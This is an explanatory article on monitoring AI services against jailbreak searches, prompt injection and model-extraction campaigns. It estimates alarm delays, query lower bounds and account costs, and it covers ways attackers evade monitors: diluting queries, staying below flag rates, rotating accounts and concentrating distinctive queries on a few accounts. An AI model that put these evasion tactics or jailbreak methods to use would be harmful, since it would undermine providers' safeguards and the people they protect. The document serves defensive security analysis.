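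Singh tested the argument on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. Singh then continued the attacks in one copy of each run but not in the other. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with attacks and in none of the 191 without. In another experiment, the attacker was a language model that had to guess from noisy signals whether the assessment had ended. On average, it estimated the probability that the assessment had ended at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. Better information raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks, although the difference could be zero under the most pessimistic treatment of missing outcomes.

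Continued monitoring limits the damage, especially with Singh's mixture test, which keeps excess violations to roughly $\sqrt H$. The single-rate test fails against an attacker who stays below the rate at which the test's total stops rising, which is the same 4% flag rate for the example classifier. In Singh's worst-case calculations over 100 tasks in two simulated robot environments, the mixture test allowed about 14 excess violations in each environment, compared with 35 and 24 for the single-rate test.

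The $\sqrt H$ limit counts violations above the highest rate the provider accepts as normal. If the provider sets that rate too high to avoid false alarms, the attacker can use the whole margin on every task. The limit also holds only if an alarm stops the attacker permanently, but an attacker who can open a new account gets a new allowance.

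## Does the alarm come before the attacker succeeds?

Whether an alarm comes early enough depends on how many queries the attack needs. In the running example, CUSUM detects an undiluted campaign after about 96 queries on average. That is early enough to interrupt an attacker who needs 10,000 queries, but much too late for one who needs ten.

### A lower limit on queries

An attacker who has to search for something can't finish until the answers have supplied enough information to find it. In 2025 Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, used this idea to derive a lower bound. Suppose that one of $K$ equally likely possibilities is the right one, that the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, and that no answer gives more than $I$ bits of information about which possibility it is. The number of queries $N$ then satisfies

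$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}$$

Identifying one of $K$ possibilities takes $\log_2 K$ bits, and $N$ answers provide at most $NI$ bits. The other terms come from Fano's inequality, a standard result on how often a guess based on too little information must be wrong.

Suppose that one prompt in a million works and the attacker accepts a 1% risk of failure. The model's answers must then supply at least 18.7 bits of information. If every query could split the remaining candidates in half, each yes-or-no answer would carry one bit, and 20 queries would be enough. If the model refuses 99% of attempts whatever the attacker has learned so far, each answer carries at most 0.08 bits, and the attacker needs at least 232 queries.

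Kaneko and Baldwin also state a simpler bound, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, which doesn't always hold. If the attacker wants the answer to a single yes-or-no question and the model reveals it, one query is enough, but this bound gives a minimum of seven for a 1% failure rate.

The bound has the same form as the delay formula $h/D$. With each query, the attacker collects up to $I$ bits and the monitor collects $D$ units of evidence, so a provider can improve its chances of raising the alarm before the attacker succeeds by increasing $D$ or reducing $I$.

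Experiments suggest that attackers need many more queries when $I$ is smaller. Kaneko and Baldwin ran three kinds of attack on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer's text, about 100 when they also saw log probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. Doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Making the model's answers less random also reduced the leak.

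With a delay of 96 queries, the example's CUSUM would typically interrupt the text-only attack about a tenth of the way through. It would raise the alarm at about the time an attacker who sees log probabilities succeeds, and too late to stop one who sees the reasoning. However, the models tested are old, and the experiments don't show how long the hardest attacks take because they stopped at 2,000 queries.

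The bound also assumes that the attacker still has to find a working prompt. An attacker who already has one when they arrive has $K=1$, and the formula then sets no minimum.

### From one query to hundreds of thousands

An attacker who uses ready-made prompts doesn't need to probe the model first, so the monitor has no earlier evidence to accumulate. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. In one attack, software rewrote each request once with human persuasion techniques, without using the model's reply. The attack succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, 3.0% to Opus 4.8 and 7.6% to Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

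Another attack tried variations of each prompt and used the replies to choose the next ones. It was set to use at most about 36 prompts per request, and it succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of requests. Against the two Fable models, just over half of the successes came in the first of three rounds. An alarm after 96 queries would therefore miss nearly every successful search for a single answer. It would still limit an attacker with many requests, who could run fewer than three full-length searches per account before the alarm.

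Franco did not test the monitoring that a real service would add. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's higher rates.

The searches failed on more than 90% of requests, so an attacker who wants an answer to one of those requests has to keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once within 90 attempts and a 98% chance within 400. By the same formula, the chance is 62% at the example's average delay before the alarm. To keep it below 10%, the provider would need a model on which attempts succeed less than about once in 900.

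Real requests don't all have the same odds of success, though. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried random variations of each request and found that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while others succeeded rarely or not at all in 100 tries. The average number of queries needed can therefore be misleading for both groups. If half of all requests need one query and half need 10,000, the average is about 5,000, but the alarm comes far too late for the easy half and very early for the hard half.

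Success rates for prompt injection are similarly uneven. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer screen without safeguards. If every attempt had that chance independently, at least one in 25 would almost always succeed. After 200 attempts, however, the success rate was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

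With more tries, attackers can succeed on many of the harder requests too. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), about 10,000 tries per request were enough for most requests to medium-sized open-weight models. Large numbers of tries can also exaggerate success, because the software that grades the answers makes mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that even a small error rate adds up. A grader that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 60% chance of reporting at least one false success in 90 tries.

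UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports automated attacks that defeated two deployed classifiers after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries. The attacks used accounts that were exempt from bans. The paper recommends monitoring across interactions.

### The cost in accounts

An alarm makes a long search harder but doesn't restart it, because an attacker who loses an account keeps everything learned so far and can continue from another one. The following table shows roughly how many accounts the attacker would lose before succeeding. It assumes that the attacker sends only attack queries, that each alarm closes one account, and that the provider can't link the accounts. The threshold is 13.8, and the CUSUM is designed for the flag rate shown.

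| Attack | Queries needed | Accounts lost if 10% of queries are flagged | Accounts lost if 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short automated search | Up to 36 | 0 | Up to 4 |
| Adaptive search that sees only answers | 1,000 | 10 | 120 |
| Repeated random variations | 10,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Search against a deployed classifier | 660,000 | 6,900 | 77,000 |

If half of the attack queries are flagged, the alarm comes after about nine queries. The search in the bottom row would then use up about 77,000 accounts, more than three times as many as Anthropic counted in the three campaigns it described in February 2026. If the provider kept the CUSUM designed for a 10% flag rate, the alarm would come after about 12.5 queries, and the attacker would need about 53,000 accounts.

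Diluting the attack with ordinary queries would reduce the number of accounts the attacker needs. If the attacker sent nine ordinary queries for every attack query, each account's flag rate would fall to 5.9%. Even a CUSUM designed for that rate would take about 240 queries to raise the alarm, 24 of them attacks. The search would then need about 27,000 accounts instead of 77,000, but 6.6 million queries instead of 660,000.

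The 50% flag rate is an assumption, and the true rate probably varies a lot between models. In Franco's test, Fable 5 returned an empty response in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. The test counted a whole search as one attempt, so these aren't quite rates per query.

The alarm has to come while the attacker is still searching for techniques that work, as a real campaign shows. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

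If the example's CUSUM counted each rejection as a flag, six in a row would set off the alarm. But once the attacker switches to techniques that work, few requests are rejected, so the CUSUM gets little new evidence. A monitor that misses the test phase has to rely on other signs, such as thousands of similar requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test before the larger campaign began, or how many accounts the laboratory used for the test.

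### Extraction succeeds a little at a time

Model extraction succeeds gradually, so the useful measure is how much the attacker has gained by the time of the alarm. Khilar estimated this by training a small model, with 360 million parameters, on the questions and answers that each simulated campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Its score rose by 7.5 percentage points after training on 1,000 mathematics queries, by 10.4 points after 3,000 and by 15.9 points after 10,000.

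The next table combines those gains with the typical time of the first alarm, for a campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week. The detection times come from the 17 later weeks that Khilar didn't use to design the monitor.

| How the monitor finds a group | Campaign | Points gained by the first weekly alarm | Points gained by the anytime-valid alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and direction | Undiluted | 8.8 | 12.7 |
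| Length and direction | Half diluted | No alarm in 16 weeks | No alarm in 16 weeks |
| Direction only | Undiluted | 8.8 | Not tested |
| Direction only | Half diluted | 5.6 | Not tested |
| Direction only, up to 20 groups | Undiluted | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Direction only, up to 20 groups | Half diluted | No alarm in 16 weeks | Alarm in a quarter of runs |

All three monitors typically detected the undiluted campaign in its first week, the earliest that a weekly check allows. By then the attacker had 8.8 of the 15.9 points, or 55%. Checking more often would help only a little, because the attacker already had 7.5 points after 1,000 queries, partway through the week. The anytime-valid test gives a stronger guarantee against false alarms, but it did not raise an alarm until the third week, which let the attacker gain another 3.9 points.

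An even earlier alarm would be too late if the attacker's model already has most of the skill. Khilar also trained a different model, with 500 million parameters, which gained 9.8 points from the first 100 queries and nothing more from 900. It probably learned how to present its answers, not how to do mathematics. Replacing half of the mathematics questions with ordinary ones didn't reduce its gain, so the attacker could hide without losing any of it.

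Hiding the campaign reduced the attacker's gains much more when the model had to learn the skill itself. Replacing half of the questions with ordinary ones lowered the 360-million-parameter model's gain by 2.8 to 3.8 points, because it learned nothing useful from the ordinary ones. The campaign designed to be hardest to detect used only real users' prompts and gained 2.2 points from 3,000 queries, compared with 10.4 for the undiluted campaign.

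The most successful fully covert campaign used mathematics problems rewritten in the style of real users. It gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the undiluted gain. A shortage of convincing questions limited the campaign, since its final selection was equivalent to only about 151 distinct ones.

These results come from a very small test. The 42% limit is based on one model, one set of 400 problems and two training runs per campaign. The covert campaigns' gains were between 4 and 18 extra problems solved. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs, whereas a real attacker would collect them from the target model. A company that relays its own customers' requests has plenty of natural questions, so it may not face this trade-off at all.

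The campaigns Anthropic describes collected far more data than Khilar's, up to 151 million exchanges in one case. Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than the attackers collected. If so, some attackers had probably gained a lot before Anthropic stopped them.

A provider can also make each answer less valuable, so that an attacker needs more queries. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Several laboratories found ways to recover the full reasoning anyway, according to the same report.

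### What happens after the alarm

Banning accounts may only move a campaign to other accounts, as Anthropic found when Alibaba's traffic shifted to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also require identity checks, and it bans accounts that fail them.

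Stronger safeguards can lead an attacker to switch targets. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after the safeguards made its attacks less effective. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

Bans may also miss most of a campaign if the attacker can influence which accounts the monitor flags. Khilar simulated a campaign of 50 accounts that gave its most distinctive queries to just five of them. The monitor that uses length and direction still raised an alarm, but it flagged only those five accounts. The direction-only monitor flagged about half of the other 45.

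Each refusal or ban also gives the attacker information. If the service shows every flag and flags 10% of attack queries, the flags carry up to 0.47 bits per query. If it hides the flags and the attacker sees only a ban every 96 queries on average, the bans carry at most 0.08 bits per query. For an attacker who learns only from these signals, hiding the flags makes the lower bound on the number of queries needed almost six times as high.

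To keep a flag hidden, however, the service must either answer the query, which may give the attacker what they wanted, or return a deliberately poor answer, which misleads honest users too. Hidden flags are better suited to weak evidence, where no single answer does much harm, than to requests the model must refuse.

Slowing accounts down can provide evidence as well as limit the damage. Khilar's test for linked accounts slows a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and watches similar accounts for extra traffic. It relies on the provider's random schedule instead of a model of ordinary traffic.

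Let $Z$ be the schedule that the provider used, $Y$ the traffic from the watched accounts, and $V(Z,Y)$ the increase in that traffic associated with the slowdowns. The provider recalculates $V$ for every other schedule $Z'$ that it could have drawn, which gives the p-value

$$p=P_{Z'}\bigl(V(Z',Y)\ge V(Z,Y)\bigr)$$

With 12 weeks there are 4,094 possible schedules, excluding the two in which every week is the same. If the watched accounts don't respond to the slowdowns, the real schedule is another random draw, so a p-value of 1% or less occurs at most 1% of the time. In 120 simulated runs where the watched accounts didn't respond, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level.

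Simulated campaigns that didn't move their work to the watched accounts escaped the test but lost 40% of their output. The test can't find linked accounts if the suspected group already contains the whole campaign.

It is also slow. If it moved its work to other accounts, a campaign of 1,640 queries a week would send nearly 20,000 in 12 weeks, about twice as many as Khilar's small model needed to gain 15.9 points.
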